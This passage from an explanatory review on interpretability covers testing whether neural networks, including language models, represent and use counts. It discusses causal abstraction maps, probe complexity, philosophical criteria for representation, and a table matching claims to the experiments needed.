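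- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers.

If each picture produces different activations, a sufficiently flexible map can identify both pictures from them, calculate that the algorithm would answer 7, and choose activations that make the network output 7. The map then does the counting itself, which is also the problem with a probe of unlimited complexity.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. On the task of naming the recipient, an eight-layer map fitted their chosen algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps fitted almost perfectly only in the fully trained model.

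Restricting the map guards against this problem, which Sutter and colleagues note doesn't arise with linear maps. They also note that their proof doesn't guarantee that a map will work on new inputs. But testing on new examples of the same kind isn't enough, because maps fitted random networks perfectly even on held-out examples. A stricter test would use new kinds of display and run the same search on an untrained network for comparison.

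Linear maps would miss a variable that a network stores in another form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but reports no known case of a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. The count in Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a curve, but the curve lies in six dimensions that a linear map can pick out.

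### What philosophers require of a representation

What makes a state a representation, whether information, influence or something more, is partly a philosophical question. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable form, and states that the system uses. They don't rank these notions, since each suits different research. A linear probe can read the count in Huang and Chang's late block tokens, so the count is in a usable form, but the network doesn't seem to use it there.

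The information a state carries is not enough to show that the state is wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing glasses that flip the visual image, so she reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her visual state carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so we can call it wrong only by considering how she uses it.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns these ideas into three criteria, with an experiment for each. The activations must carry information about a property, which a probe can test. The system must use that information, so removing it should make the output worse "in an expected way". The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property, so correcting a wrong state should improve the output.

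The phrase about expected damage excludes many misleading ablations. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If researchers remove the information that the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. A switch to "was" would be a different kind of change. Similarly, a dot counter that has lost its count should still answer with a number, and should still name the dots' colour if it could before. Harding also requires the edit to leave probe readings for other properties unchanged, but admits that real experiments can only approximate this.

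A correction test for counting would find displays that a network miscounts, set only its internal count to the true value, and check whether the answer becomes right. Research on counting has rarely used this test. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a correct character count with a false one and got the predicted mistake. The repairs to miscounting language models changed weights or whole layers, not just the count.

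On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, as Harding describes it, a state represents something only if the information it carries helps to explain how the system performs a function established by learning or selection. Number-tuned units in a network with random weights would represent nothing, because the network has no function yet. Such units in a network trained to recognise objects would represent number only if tracking number helps the network to recognise objects. Yetman objects to tying representation to a particular task, because the resulting claims explain less about what a system does in other tasks.

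In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for saying that a language model has beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. For this purpose, they consider it redundant to require separately that error be possible. For counts, coherence would mean that in a passage about cats and dogs, the model's internal counts of each add up to its internal count of animals. Uniformity would mean that the model represents counts the same way in different kinds of text. Qwen3-8B did badly on uniformity, because its count directions for artificial and everyday passages were nearly perpendicular. A network can use a count without meeting either standard, but both matter for the stronger claim that it has a general concept of number.

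### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The count is readable | A simple probe succeeds on new displays and beats controls matched to shortcuts such as length |
| The signal is number, not area, length or time | One fixed probe keeps working when these vary independently of number |
| A group of units matters for counting | Removing the whole group harms counting more than other disturbances of the same size, and spares other abilities |
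| The answer depends on the count | Replacing one count with another gives the predicted number in most cases, by a route that is active in ordinary runs |
| The network does not use the count at a given point | Patches there barely move the scores, even when later layers can't overwrite them or compensate |
| The network follows a particular counting procedure | Swapping intermediate results through a linear map gives the predicted answers, and the same search fails on an untrained network |
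| The network represents an option that it rejects | Its signal is present before the choice, and strengthening that signal makes the network choose it |
| The network represents an option's value | Changing only that value inside the network shifts its choices by the predicted amount, with the other offers held constant |
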